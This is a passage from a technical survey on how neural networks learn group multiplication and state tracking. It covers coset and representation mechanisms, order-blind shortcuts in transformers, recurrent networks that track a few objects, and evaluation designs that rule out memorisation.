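Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S_5 and S_6 but reached a different conclusion. They argued that the hidden units sort permutations into cosets and that the network does no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign.

A unit can test whether the product ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5, which happens when a moves it to some place k and b moves it from k to 5. The unit adds two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether a moves the object in place 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether b moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5. If a moves place 1 to place 2 and b moves place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If b moves place 4 to place 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. Any sum other than zero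 means that ab does not move 1 to 5. When the sum is positive, the unit lowers the scores of the 24 candidates that do, which form a coset. A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with the signs reversed handles those. Units for all 25 pairs of places together identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues compared each hidden unit with all 156 subgroups of S_5 or all 1,455 subgroups of S_6. For the great majority of units, the input values hardly varied within the cosets of the best-fitting subgroup. Deleting the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on S_5, and at 98% and 99% in the remaining two. To test the mechanism, they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the negative sums, lowered the loss.

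Much of this evidence could not distinguish the two accounts, because they predict almost the same scores. In S_5, the trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace for abc^{-1} is therefore the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. Counting the cosets that ab and c share gives a number one higher.

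### How the two accounts fit together

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a structure that contains both patterns. In S_3 the method needs nine units, one for each pair of places (i, j). Places 1, 2 and 3 can be given the values 2, 0 and −2. The unit for (i, j) takes the value of the place that a moves i to and subtracts the value of the place that b moves to j. If the result is positive, the unit subtracts it from the score of every candidate that moves i to j.

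For a = (12) and b = (23), the product is the leftward rotation L, and the methods score the six candidates as follows.

| Candidate c | e | (12) | (23) | (13) | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that c and ab move to the same place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Trace of the 2 × 2 matrix of abc^{-1} | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Score from the nine units | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

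The correct product always gets the highest score. Each unit that counts against a candidate c takes the difference between two values. When c = ab, the two values in each unit belong to the same position, so every difference is zero. Any other candidate pairs the same values in a different order, so the differences add up to zero but are not all zero. At least one is therefore positive, which lowers that candidate's score.

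The values 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of a triangle's corners along one direction in the plane. A unit's input from the element a depends only on where a moves one corner, so it is constant on cosets. The 2 × 2 matrices act on the same plane, so this input is also a combination of the matrix entries. In S_5 the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a complete circuit has 25 units.

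This account explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned the standard representation of S_5 much more often than the same representation multiplied by the sign, although both are four-dimensional. The smallest set of points that the second representation permutes has ten members, so the representation needs 100 units. Across all the representations of S_5, the number of points, not the dimension, predicts how often networks learn each one.

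Wu and colleagues tested how much each account explained by writing a program that uses the account to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. In the combined account, the idealised scores depend on a, b and c only through a^{-1}cb^{-1}, so checking one pair of inputs checks them all. The program then bounds the difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones, and counts the cells of the multiplication table where this difference is too small to change the answer. If an account misses something important, the accuracy the program can prove is low.

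They applied this to 100 networks trained on 40% of the S_5 table. Using the combined account, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the program took about a third of the time needed to try all the inputs. Using the coset account alone, they got a lower bound of 0% for every network. The 0% bounds are weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal account into a bound requires worst-case assumptions, some of which may have been too severe. The high bounds are much stronger evidence for the combined account, since they hold whatever the interpreter believes.

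Intervention experiments were less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The dispute therefore ended with the coset and representation accounts merged, but the merged account has a substantial gap. All 100 networks showed both patterns in their individual units, but in 45 of them the units did not combine as the account requires. Some of these 45 lacked units for certain pairs of points, and others used inconsistent directions for the projection.

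### How training reaches the rule

Chughtai and colleagues measured lookup and rule separately throughout the training of their main S_5 network. They isolated the rule by keeping only the parts of the hidden layer that belong to the two representations, and isolated lookup by deleting those parts and measuring the loss on the training cells.

In the first 2,000 passes through the data, the network memorised. From then until about pass 87,000, accuracy on hidden cells stayed low, but the loss without the representations rose, so the network's answers on the training cells increasingly depended on the rule. The remains of the lookup disappeared and the hidden cells came out right only between passes 87,000 and 120,000. The sum of the squared weights fell from pass 2,000 to pass 120,000, which suggests that weight decay favoured the rule because the rule needed smaller weights. The sudden jump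 in accuracy came at the end of this gradual change. Its timing also depends on the training method, since Wu and colleagues needed about a tenth as many passes after changing how they applied weight decay.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training can produce these representations in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For any finite group, and with probability one over the random starting weights, each unit ends up using a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) under an idealised form of gradient training. Within that representation, the unit's coefficients form matrices of rank one, meaning each is a column times a row. Marchetti and colleagues point out that this is essentially the structure Wu and colleagues found.

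The theorem assumes that the network sees the complete table, so it does not show that a network trained on part of the table would get the rest right. For abelian groups, He, Wang and colleagues also show that the units spread evenly over the representations and that their errors cancel, as in a majority vote, so together they give the right answer. For non-abelian groups, the theorem describes the individual units but not yet the whole computation.

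### Are abelian tables easier?

Power and colleagues found that networks tended to need a smaller share of the table to learn operations in which order does not matter, such as x + y, than close relatives in which it does, such as x − y. They suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the positions of its inputs and treat x + y and y + x as the same question. If such a network sees a random half of the table, about half of the hidden cells off the diagonal have their mirror image among the training cells, and the network can answer those by symmetry without having learned to add.

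The comparison with x − y is limited evidence about groups, because subtraction is not associative and so is not a group operation. It shows only that symmetry helps. Comparing Z_97 with S_5 instead would mix the effect of operand order with that of table size, since the same percentage of a larger table contains more examples. Wu and colleagues used 40% of the S_5 table but 80% of the S_4 table, which has only 576 cells.

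Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on two groups of 118 elements, the abelian Z_118 and the non-abelian group of rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon. The final average loss on hidden cells was about 0.000005 for the first and 0.000006 for the second. Networks can therefore learn both tables almost perfectly, but these figures do not show whether one needs more data than the other. Nobody in this line of work has measured the minimum share of the table that a network must see to learn the rest, for an abelian and a non-abelian group of equal size.

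### More letters, more elements

Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, use "word" to mean an expression in two inputs, such as aba^{-1}, not a sequence of independent elements. They trained two-layer networks on several groups and expressions, and the networks learned all of them if the hidden layer was wide enough. For an expression of eleven letters, counting repetitions, on a group of 16 elements, networks with 32 hidden units trained on 60% of the table had a median accuracy of 100% on the held-out cells over 20 runs. The table has one cell for each pair (a, b), 256 in this case, however long the expression is, so the result does not extend to sequences of eleven different elements.

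Their analysis also gives a way to count the units a rule saves. In their simplified network, each unit multiplies two numbers, one from each input. A unit that responds to only one pair of inputs stores one cell of the multiplication table, so 36 units can store the whole table for S_3. Nine units are enough if the network uses the group's representations. Each of the two one-dimensional representations takes one unit, and the 2 × 2 matrices take seven, because Volker Strassen found a way to multiply such matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Shutman and colleagues found that training often reached the smallest number of units their theory allows.

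For sequences of k different elements, a single hidden layer soon becomes impractical. Marchetti and colleagues explain why. A hidden unit adds up contributions from all the inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the sum, but the rule needs products of k numbers, one from each input. For two numbers, two squaring units can do this, since

z_1 z_2 = ¼[(z_1 + z_2)² − (z_1 − z_2)²].

For k numbers, the same trick needs a sum for each pattern of plus and minus signs, or about 2^k units. Even if the units compute exact k-th powers, every method needs at least 2^(k−1) of them.

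Marchetti and colleagues prove that a width of (k + 1)2^k times the sum of n^(k+1) over the nontrivial irreducible representations is enough, where n is a representation's dimension and each pair of complex conjugates counts once. Their formula gives these widths for two groups of 60 elements.

| Length of word | Number of words | Sufficient width for Z_60 | Sufficient width for A_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
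| 2 | 3,600 | 360 | 2,916 |
| 4 | about 13 million | 2,400 | 370,800 |
| 10 | about 6 × 10^17 | 337,920 | about 6 × 10^11 |

The formula gives a larger width for A_5 than for Z_60 because the nontrivial representations of A_5 have dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5, while those of Z_60 all have dimension 1. The formula describes one construction, so a better one might narrow the gap between the two groups, but not remove the factor of 2^k. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups with words of two to six elements, the width at which networks succeeded grew roughly as the formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often reached a low error with partial solutions.

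Associativity removes the need for exponential width. A recurrent network can reuse the two-element solution at every step, so the widths in the first row are enough for words of any length. A deeper feedforward network can multiply neighbouring pairs and finish in about log_2 k layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct both networks by hand and do not prove that training finds them. In their one experiment with trained recurrent networks, which used an abelian group, the learned weights resembled the construction.

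Marchetti and colleagues predict that two-layer networks with very small initial weights favour low-dimensional representations more strongly as words get longer. In S_3, they observed that the delay between learning the sign and learning the 2 × 2 representation grew as the words went from two to five elements. During that delay, the network can classify the product as a swap or not, but can't identify which swap it is.

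### From one multiplication to many

A network that fills in the hidden cells of the S_5 table has a rule for one multiplication. To multiply a long word, it must also apply the rule to its own results. In the table task, the network receives both inputs as tokens and outputs a list of scores, so each product in a sequence has to be converted into a form that the rule can take as input. The recurrent construction makes this connection by multiplying the output weights of the two-element network by its input weights. Training on the table alone does not require a network to learn this connection.

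Small errors also accumulate, so a network that is nearly perfect on the multiplication table can still fail on long sequences. If each multiplication is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the network multiplies a sequence of 100 elements without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% accuracy per multiplication, this rises to about 99%.

Learning the multiplication table also does not distinguish solvable from non-solvable groups, because their word problems differ in difficulty only as the words get longer. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks that learned the tables of both the solvable group Z_113 and the non-solvable group A_5.

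A network that fails to generalise a multiplication table can still compose. If it has stored the full table, as the networks of Merrill and colleagues could, it can multiply words of any length correctly by using each result in the next lookup. For long words, then, whether the network can reuse a result matters more than whether it finds a single product by lookup or by a rule.

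## Partly right answers: tracking only a class of possible products

A network that cannot reuse its own results may still score well above chance on long words. In S_3, a network can tell whether the product is a swap by counting the swaps in the word. That leaves three candidates, so a random pick among them is right one time in three, compared with one in six for a guess among all the elements. The network can get this score on words of any length without multiplying any elements.

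### What counting can reveal

The same shortcut works in many other non-abelian groups. The group's commutators, the products xyx^{-1}y^{-1} from Barrington's proof, determine how far it narrows down the product. They generate a normal subgroup, the commutator subgroup, whose cosets form an abelian quotient. In S_3 this subgroup consists of e, L and R, and its cosets are the two classes that can be distinguished by counting swaps. Every coset has as many elements as the commutator subgroup, a number usually written f.

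Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, call a model order-blind if its output depends only on how often each element occurs in the word. They prove that, for words of three or more elements, an order-blind model can always identify the class of the product but can be certain of nothing more. The first half holds because the classes multiply like elements of an abelian group, so the counts are enough. For the second half, take any elements x, y and z. An order-blind model must give the same output for xyz as for xzy. These two products differ by a commutator, since

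xyz = xzy · (y^{-1}z^{-1}yz),

and every commutator arises from some choice of y and z. Because x is free as well, xzy can be any element of the group. Multiplying the product by a commutator therefore never changes the output, so the output can depend only on the class.

Even so, the counts can make some members of a class more likely than others. A word in S_3 that contains (12) twice and (23) once has three possible orders. Two give (23), one gives (13), and none gives (12), so a model that answers (23) is right two times in three. Averaged over all words of three elements, the best accuracy a model can reach on S_3 without using order is 63%.

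This advantage disappears as words get longer. Shuffling a long word in S_3 changes the signs of many rotations, so their signed sum becomes almost equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 modulo 3. Let C_t be the best possible order-blind accuracy on words of length t whose elements come uniformly from the whole group. Zhang and Li prove that C_t never increases with t and that

0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)).

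For S_3 at length 17, the right-hand side is 2/3 × √(20 / 262,144), or about 0.006, so no order-blind model can exceed 33.9% accuracy. The true maximum is about 33.5%. At length 100, an order-blind model can beat 1/3 by less than 10^{-14}.

Group theorists knew a related fact, the Dénes–Hermann theorem, which *Products of all elements in a loop* (2010) extends beyond groups. Multiplying all the elements of a finite group together, once each, in every possible order gives exactly f different results. For S_3, the 720 orders give only the three swaps.

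### Transformers that learn the class and stop

An order-blind model can reach an accuracy of at most 1/f, and trained transformers often end up almost exactly at that limit. Zhang and Li trained transformers with four layers and about three million parameters to give the running product at every position of words of length 100. Each network was trained on about 19 million words, or twice as many for some groups. For each group, the table gives the range across three networks of the accuracy averaged over positions 17 to 100. SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices with entries modulo 3.

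| Group | Elements | Class size f | Guessing rate | 1/f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_8 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 100% | 98.5–99.5% |
| S_3 | 6 | 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A_4 | 12 | 4 | 8.3% | 25% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 4.2% | 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| S_4 | 24 | 12 | 4.2% | 8.3% | about 8.3% |
| S_5 | 120 | 60 | 0.83% | 1.67% | 1.3–1.7% |
| A_5 | 60 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.67% | about 1.7% |

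The control was Z_8, which is abelian, so each class has one member and a network that adds up the word has the full answer. A_5 has only one class, the whole group, so counting gives no information about the product of a long word, and the networks stayed at chance. A_4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, but the classes of SL(2,3) are twice as large, and accuracy on that group was half as high.

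One of the A_4 networks gave an answer in the right class 99.96% of the time, but the right element only 24.98% of the time. It split its probability almost evenly among the four members of the class, differing from an even split by an average of 0.0002 bits, and put about 0.05% outside the class. Zhang and Li also trained linear classifiers to read the missing information from the hidden layers of such networks. The classifiers identified the class almost perfectly, but picked the right member about 25% of the time, which is chance. The hidden layers could still hold the missing information in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

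Much longer training did not solve the problem. After five million updates, or about 1.28 billion words, one S_4 network was exact only up to position 9, meaning that it was right at least 75% of the time at each of the first nine positions. From position 17 onwards, its answers had the right parity 99.67% of the time, but only 8.28% of those were the right element, close to the 1/12 expected from guessing among elements of that parity. On D_4, the group of eight symmetries of a square, a run of the same length was exact up to position 37 at its best and position 21 at the end.

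Lack of depth may explain part of this, because the doubling method can multiply only 16 elements in four layers. With twelve layers it could multiply 4,096. But when Zhang and Li trained 36 twelve-layer networks on S_5, 31 of them tracked parity for at least 20 more positions than the exact product, and none learned the two together. The networks had a fixed training budget, so some might have gone further. Parity can also be a first step towards the full answer, as it was for some of the language models trained on S_3 and S_5 in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025).

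### Shuffling the word

An order-blind model would achieve an accuracy of 1/f, but that accuracy doesn't prove that a network ignores order. To test this, Zhang and Li randomly reordered the elements read so far at each position and compared the network's predictions before and after. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 bit for completely different ones. In 28 networks trained on seven groups, the average change beyond the exact opening stretch was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits, so the networks were nearly, but not necessarily strictly, order-blind there. Within that stretch, shuffling did change the predictions, so the networks could use order over short distances.

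Some transformers learned more than the abelian classes. In another experiment, Zhang and Li adapted the training set-up of Liu and colleagues and drew the inputs from only part of each group. Five of the 21 networks, which covered seven groups, showed signs of a finer quotient. One of the five was trained on S_4 with only odd permutations as inputs. It sorted the products into six classes of four elements. These classes form a copy of S_3, which is non-abelian, so finding the class requires the order of the inputs. The network was nearly always right about the class up to position 20, but only 72% of the time at position 100. When the class was right, the element was right 25.01% of the time. In the three networks that had learned a non-abelian quotient, shuffling the inputs changed the predicted class by 0.24 to 0.54 bits and the predicted abelian class by at most 0.02 bits.

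When the inputs are restricted, counting can even give the exact product. For words in D_4 that contain only a quarter turn and a reflection, three parities determine the product: the number of turns, the number of reflections, and the number of turns at even positions. A turn followed by a reflection differs from a reflection followed by a turn only in the third parity. Three-layer transformers trained on such words reached more than 99.9% accuracy. When Zhang and Li added the identity element as a third input, such counts no longer determined the product. The networks were then exact only for the first 23 to 26 positions, and after that they picked the right member of the class half the time. A perfect score on words built from two generators may therefore come from a few parity counts.

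### Why training may not separate the members of a class

Every training example gives the exact product, so the training loss rewards a network for telling the members of a class apart, but these rewards may cancel when averaged over many examples. Take any word in S_3 with product q, and multiply its first element on the left by e, L or R. The three resulting words have the products q, Lq and Rq, which make up one class. If the network treats the three words alike, each word pushes it towards a different answer, and together they push it towards an even split across the class, which it already gives.

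To measure the cancellation, Zhang and Li calculated how each correct label pushes the network's parameters, keeping only the part that distinguishes members of a class. They then divided the length of the summed push by the total length of the separate pushes. The ratio is 1 if all the pushes point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. In nine networks trained on A_4, SL(2,3) and S_4, it was between 0.008 and 0.033 at position 40.

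The pushes do not always cancel when the output is evenly split. Consider a model with one parameter θ, an input x that is 1 or −1, and a score θx for answering "positive", which is the correct answer only when x is 1. At θ = 0 the model gives both answers equal probability for either input. But increasing θ improves the answer to both inputs, so both examples push θ in the same direction. For the pushes to cancel, a change in the parameters must also affect all the variants of a word in the same way.

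Zhang and Li then altered the training signal to try to free a network from the plateau. They took a D_4 network that was exact up to position 14 and perturbed its gradients so that some of the pushes would no longer cancel. After further training, this network and the three comparison networks were all exact only up to position 13. In a separate test, they pushed a network towards the parameters it had reached later in its original training. Its accuracy improved at a few positions, but the exact stretch did not get longer. The cancellation does occur, but it is still unclear whether it causes the plateau.

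### Recurrent networks that follow a few objects

LSTM and GRU networks are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the hidden state each new input overwrites. Zhang and Li trained two-layer versions with about as many parameters as the transformers. On D_4, A_4 and S_4, all 36 networks learned to track the exact product. Most of the LSTMs briefly stayed at an accuracy of 1/f before doing so.

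Recurrent networks can also go through stages that don't correspond to any quotient. In S_3, suppose that a network follows only object C and ignores A and B. This divides the six elements into three classes according to where C ends up:

- C in place 3: e and (12)
- C in place 2: (23) and L
- C in place 1: (13) and R

The network can update the class after every input, because the place of C and the next permutation together determine the next place of C. Guessing within the class gives an accuracy of 1/2.

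A method that multiplies out pieces of a word separately cannot use these classes. Suppose the first half of a word moves C from place 3 to place 1. Where C ends up then depends on where the second half sends an object in place 1, but the class of the second half determines only where it sends an object in place 3. The three classes are right cosets of the subgroup {e, (12)}, which is not normal. Sequential updates work with right cosets of any subgroup, but combining the classes of separate pieces requires a normal subgroup.

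A_5 has no nontrivial quotient smaller than itself, but a network can still track which coset the product is in. Two objects can occupy the five places in 20 ways, and three even permutations fit each one. A network that follows two objects and guesses the rest is therefore right one time in three. All three LSTMs and all three GRUs went through this stage on A_5 and then reached about 99% accuracy or more, but one LSTM later became unstable and ended at 9%.

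The stage is visible in the wrong answers as well as in the accuracy. Suppose a network follows objects A and B, which start in places 1 and 2. On average, about 97% of the wrong answers put A and B in the right places, but only about 10% put the right objects in places 1 and 2. This is what one would expect from a network that follows two objects and guesses the other three.

On S_5, one LSTM learned to track one object, then two, then three, with accuracies near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2, and finally the full product. It never tracked parity alone. The other two LSTMs ended with accuracies near 1/2. The three GRUs learned parity first, then parity and one object, then parity and two objects. Two of them went on to track the product almost exactly, while the third stayed at an accuracy of 1/3.

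These results depend on the training settings. Zhang and Li lowered the learning rate for the GRUs after a higher one did not work. At the higher rate, the three A_5 networks were still at about 3.5% after 40,000 updates.

Ordinary transformers showed only classes that come from normal subgroups, both in a survey of 41 networks on nine groups and in five S_5 networks that Zhang and Li checked every 50 updates. The Mamba-2 state-space models they trained also stopped at 1/f when they learned the class, and none of the 21 reached 90% accuracy. One transformer went through a non-normal stage on S_4 after they modified it to feed each position's output into the next position. A rerun from the same starting weights repeated the stage, but two runs with other starting weights did not. The difference between the two kinds of network has only been observed, and no theorem prevents an ordinary transformer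 from learning a non-normal stage.

### Swapping the state between two words

Zhang and Li tested whether the recurrent networks use these classes to make their predictions. They took A_5 networks from the two-object stage and ran them on pairs of words with different classes. After 50 inputs, they replaced part of the hidden state for one word with the corresponding part from the other. The network then read the remaining 50 inputs of the first word. If that part of the hidden state carries the class, the later predictions should start from the other word's class and update it with the first word's remaining inputs.

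Out of more than 400 dimensions in the hidden state, three directions were enough to transfer the class in four of the networks, and seven were enough in the other two. After the swap, between 90.0% and 99.9% of predictions followed the transferred class. Swapping everything except these directions left 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions in the original class.

In the four networks with three directions, the average hidden states of the 20 classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, though individual hidden states scattered around these averages. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a copy of A_5, and three of them leave a given corner in place, just as three permutations in A_5 leave two given objects in place. Each input moves the 20 averages approximately as a rotation of the dodecahedron would. So these networks combine cosets with representations, much as the networks that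 multiply only two elements do.

Zhang and Li's replication on S_5, planned in advance, was less successful. They had specified the kind of stage they would accept and required it in three of five LSTMs, but only one showed it. In that network, replacing the full state transferred the class in every pair of words.

The same kind of test gave a different result in transformers. Swapping a few directions at one position changed the predicted class at that position. But when Zhang and Li replaced the whole vector at one position just before the last layer, later predictions hardly changed. Twenty positions later, the median agreement with the original class was 99.8%. This is consistent with a network that recounts the word at every position, or with one that stores the class across several positions.

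### What this means for scoring

The guessing rate alone is a poor baseline for a non-abelian group. On S_5 it is 1/120, but a model that tracks only the parity of the product and guesses among the permutations with that parity scores 1/60. So an accuracy of 1.6% is almost twice chance but is no evidence that a model composes permutations.

Chance can be a misleading baseline for the three groups of 60 elements that researchers often compare. On long random words, a model that ignores the order of the factors but is otherwise perfect scores 100% on Z_60, 25% on A_4 × Z_5, where each class has four members, and 1.67% on A_5. Its score on A_4 × Z_5 is 15 times chance, so beating chance there does not show that a model uses the order.

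Averaging accuracy over all positions also gives a model credit for a short stretch at the start of each word where its answers are exact. Zhang and Li avoid this by measuring accuracy from position 17 onwards.

Merrill and colleagues describe S_5 as the standard example of a hard word problem but run their experiments on A_5, where a model that ignores input order gets no partial credit. On long random words in A_5, accuracy clearly above 1/60 means the network is using the order of the inputs, though it may be tracking only some of the objects. A network that tracks one object scores 1/12, and one that tracks two scores 1/3.

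## Test designs that rule out memorisation

A network that uses the order of its inputs may still rely on stored pieces of the training data, or on a method that works only at the training lengths. Researchers can detect such solutions through their choice of groups, words, labels and scoring rule, but no single choice detects them all.

### Groups of equal size

Comparing Z_60, A_4 × Z_5 and A_5 rules out group size as the reason for a failure, but it doesn't show how a network succeeds. A network that only counts solves Z_60 perfectly and, as the 1/f baselines show, scores well above chance on A_4 × Z_5.

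*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* applies the same idea to single problems by generating a sequence of assignments with swaps and deriving the three easier versions from it. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables and distinct values, and their assignments are in the same positions.

### Fresh words and the multiplication table

If no test word occurs in training, a model cannot answer from a stored list. Long random words over a whole group practically never repeat, so only short words need an explicit split. *Word Problems*, jopetty's code for the experiments of Merrill and colleagues, divides the words of the tested length into separate training and test sets. By default it also adds the shorter words it has generated to the training set, with at most five million words per length.

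In many tasks a network can answer a new question by reusing the answer to a similar one from training. In the word problem this always fails when the two words differ in a single element, because changing one element always changes the product. If ugv = ukv, cancelling u and v gives g = k.

Merrill and colleagues include all 3,600 two-element products, the group's full multiplication table, in every training set. The tokens are arbitrary, so a network cannot work out an entry it has never seen unless it has already found the rule behind the table. Multiplying out a word of 100 elements takes 99 entries. If 1% of the table were missing from training, about 63% of such words would need a missing entry, and a failure could mean either that the network cannot compose or that it lacks an entry. Including the full table rules out the second explanation. Memorising the table does not undermine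 the test, because the table alone does not contain the answer to any longer word.

Leaving two-element words out of the training data would hide little of the multiplication table. When every position has a label, a word of 20 elements contains 19 entries from the table, each consisting of a running product, the next element and the new running product. About 1,700 random words would be enough to cover all 3,600 entries.

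### Longer words

Testing on words longer than any in training reveals answers and methods that only work at the training lengths. A pass is strong evidence that the network reuses a step, but a failure does not prove memorisation. For example, a transformer that has learned the doubling method in seven layers multiplies 128 elements correctly but fails on 129. However, a network that tracks only the parity of a word in S_5 can do so at any length.

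Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, point out that any finite training set can be extended to longer strings in infinitely many ways. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. To decide when to stop training and which model to keep, they used validation sets with strings of up to either 40 or 80 symbols. The 40-symbol sets show how a network extends the pattern without help from longer examples, while the 80-symbol sets show whether it can find a general solution when longer examples guide the selection. On parity, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, recurrent networks' results differed greatly between the two.

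| Network | Mean of 10 runs, short validation strings | Best of 40 runs, long validation strings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56% | 60% |
| Simple recurrent network | 71% | 100% |
| LSTM | 90% | 100% |

Researchers can also test for reuse using only the training lengths. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many training words a network needs to learn each length from 2 to L separately, then divided the total by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. If the network learns one step and reuses it at every length, the ratio is well above 1. A ratio near 1 suggests a separate method for each length. In their experiments on addition modulo 5, the settings with high ratios were also those in which networks could handle words longer than any in training.

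### Shifted frequencies and reordered words

A random string of 100 bits almost always contains between 30 and 70 ones. A network that finds the parity by counting the ones and looking up the count can therefore be nearly perfect on random strings without having learned the answer for a count of 90. Changing the share of ones at test time reveals this gap, and Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained on parity do lose accuracy under such a change. The direction of the change matters, since words in A_5 that consist mostly of the identity element e are easier than random ones.

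Pairs of words with the same elements in different orders expose a network that ignores order, whereas shifted frequencies do not. Zhang and Li apply the same principle when they reorder prefixes.

Reversing a word tests whether a network uses the order of its inputs only if the reversal changes the product. If all the inputs are swaps, the reversed word gives the inverse of the original product, so in S_3 the two products differ only when the original is one of the two rotations. A network can also pass this test while following only some of the permuted objects, since that also requires using the order of the inputs.

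### Labels and inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared labelling every position with labelling only the last, using sums of ten numbers modulo 5. With a label at every position, a six-layer transformer needed about 3,900 training words and an LSTM about 70. With only the final answer, the LSTM needed about 5,900, and the transformer did not learn the task with any amount of data they tried. Failure with only final labels may therefore reflect too little feedback. Success with labels at every position shows that a network can learn to track the product when it is trained on each intermediate result, but not that it would learn the steps without those labels.

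Inputs drawn from the whole group make every product equally likely at every length, while inputs drawn from a few generators make some shortcuts easier. In *PAR* (2026), each move in the S_5 task is one of the ten swaps or the identity. This gives 120 × 11 = 1,320 combinations of running product and input, compared with 14,400 for whole-group inputs. The products of short words are also easier to guess. After two random moves, a network that always answers e is right one time in eleven, compared with one time in 120 for whole-group inputs. Including the identity does prevent a word's length from determining its parity.

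### What the score counts

In *PAR*, the network predicts which object is in each of five boxes, and a word counts as correct only if all five answers are right. Partial solutions score differently by box than by word. A network that tracks three objects and guesses the other two gets 80% of the boxes right on average but only 50% of the words. A network that computes only the parity of the product gets 20% of the boxes right, the same as guessing, because each object is equally likely to be in any box whether the parity is even or odd.

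Multiple choice can raise the score of a partial solution. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers five candidate final states in some tests and requires the model to write out the state in others. Suppose the options for a word in S_5 are the right permutation and four random ones. A network that knows only the parity can rule out about half of the wrong options and score about 39%, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing. If it had to write out the permutation, it would score about 1.7%.

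Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because only one random word in 60 in A_5 has the product e, so a network that always answers "no" is right 98.3% of the time. Butoi and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and make many of the negatives by changing a few symbols in a positive one. One of their tasks gives a series of moves round a cycle of five positions, followed by a digit, and asks whether the digit is the final position. This is the word problem for Z_5 in yes-or-no form. The best runs of all three architectures reached only 93% accuracy, and the mistakes were mostly on strings with the right format but the wrong digit.

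Many papers reduce a curve of accuracies to one number. Merrill and colleagues report the smallest number of layers that gets more than 90% of whole words right. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports the longest tested length at which accuracy is at least 90%. These cutoffs treat a model at 89% the same as one at chance, and a model that passes at the longest tested length might also pass at much longer ones.

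The number of runs behind a result also matters. For each model, group and depth, Chung and colleagues trained 81 networks with different settings and random seeds and reported the best. If each run had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 81 would succeed 98% of the time. The best run therefore shows what an architecture can learn, but an average over runs is needed to show what it usually learns. On S_3, a two-layer recurrent network whose gates depend only on the input reached length 1,000 in its best run, but over three seeds with the same settings the mean was 467 and the standard deviation 462. Chung and colleagues publish both the best and the mean, and their tanh recurrent network reached 1,000 with every seed.

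### How errors compound

A network that is 99.9% accurate per step, with independent mistakes, gets every step right in only about 37% of 1,000-step words. Its accuracy on final answers would be about the same, because in a group a wrong running product stays wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first. Its accuracy averaged over all positions in the word would be 63%. Mistakes lower the score less in tasks where inputs overwrite information, because a later assignment can erase an earlier mistake.

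In trained recurrent networks the mistakes are usually not independent. The hidden state drifts gradually, and the answers stay correct until the drift becomes too large. Chung and colleagues prove that state-space models cannot correct this drift. Take a word whose product is e, such as (12), (12) in S_3. After reading it, an exact model must return to the hidden state it started from, whichever element that state represents. Each update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, so the whole word also acts as a map h → Ah + b. Let c_g and c_k be the states that represent two elements g and k. The map leaves both unchanged, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

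A(c_g − c_k) = c_g − c_k.

The matrix A therefore cannot shrink the directions that separate the elements, so any error in those directions stays. New errors add to it, and if they point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the length of the word. A tanh network can pull nearby states back towards the right one, because its response depends on the current state.

The theorem assumes exact tracking, which trained models only approximate, but the measurements fit the theorem. In the state-space and related models that Chung and colleagues trained on S_3, accuracy fell below 90% at about the length where the spread of hidden states around each element's average became as large as the smallest gap between two averages. That length varied widely between models, so accuracy at the training length is a poor guide to accuracy far beyond it. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained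 six models on words of length 16 and tested them up to length 64. Two recurrent networks stayed above 96% at every length on all three tasks. The other four, including Mamba and a transformer, got worse with length and ended between 48% and 93%.

### Holding out adjacent pairs

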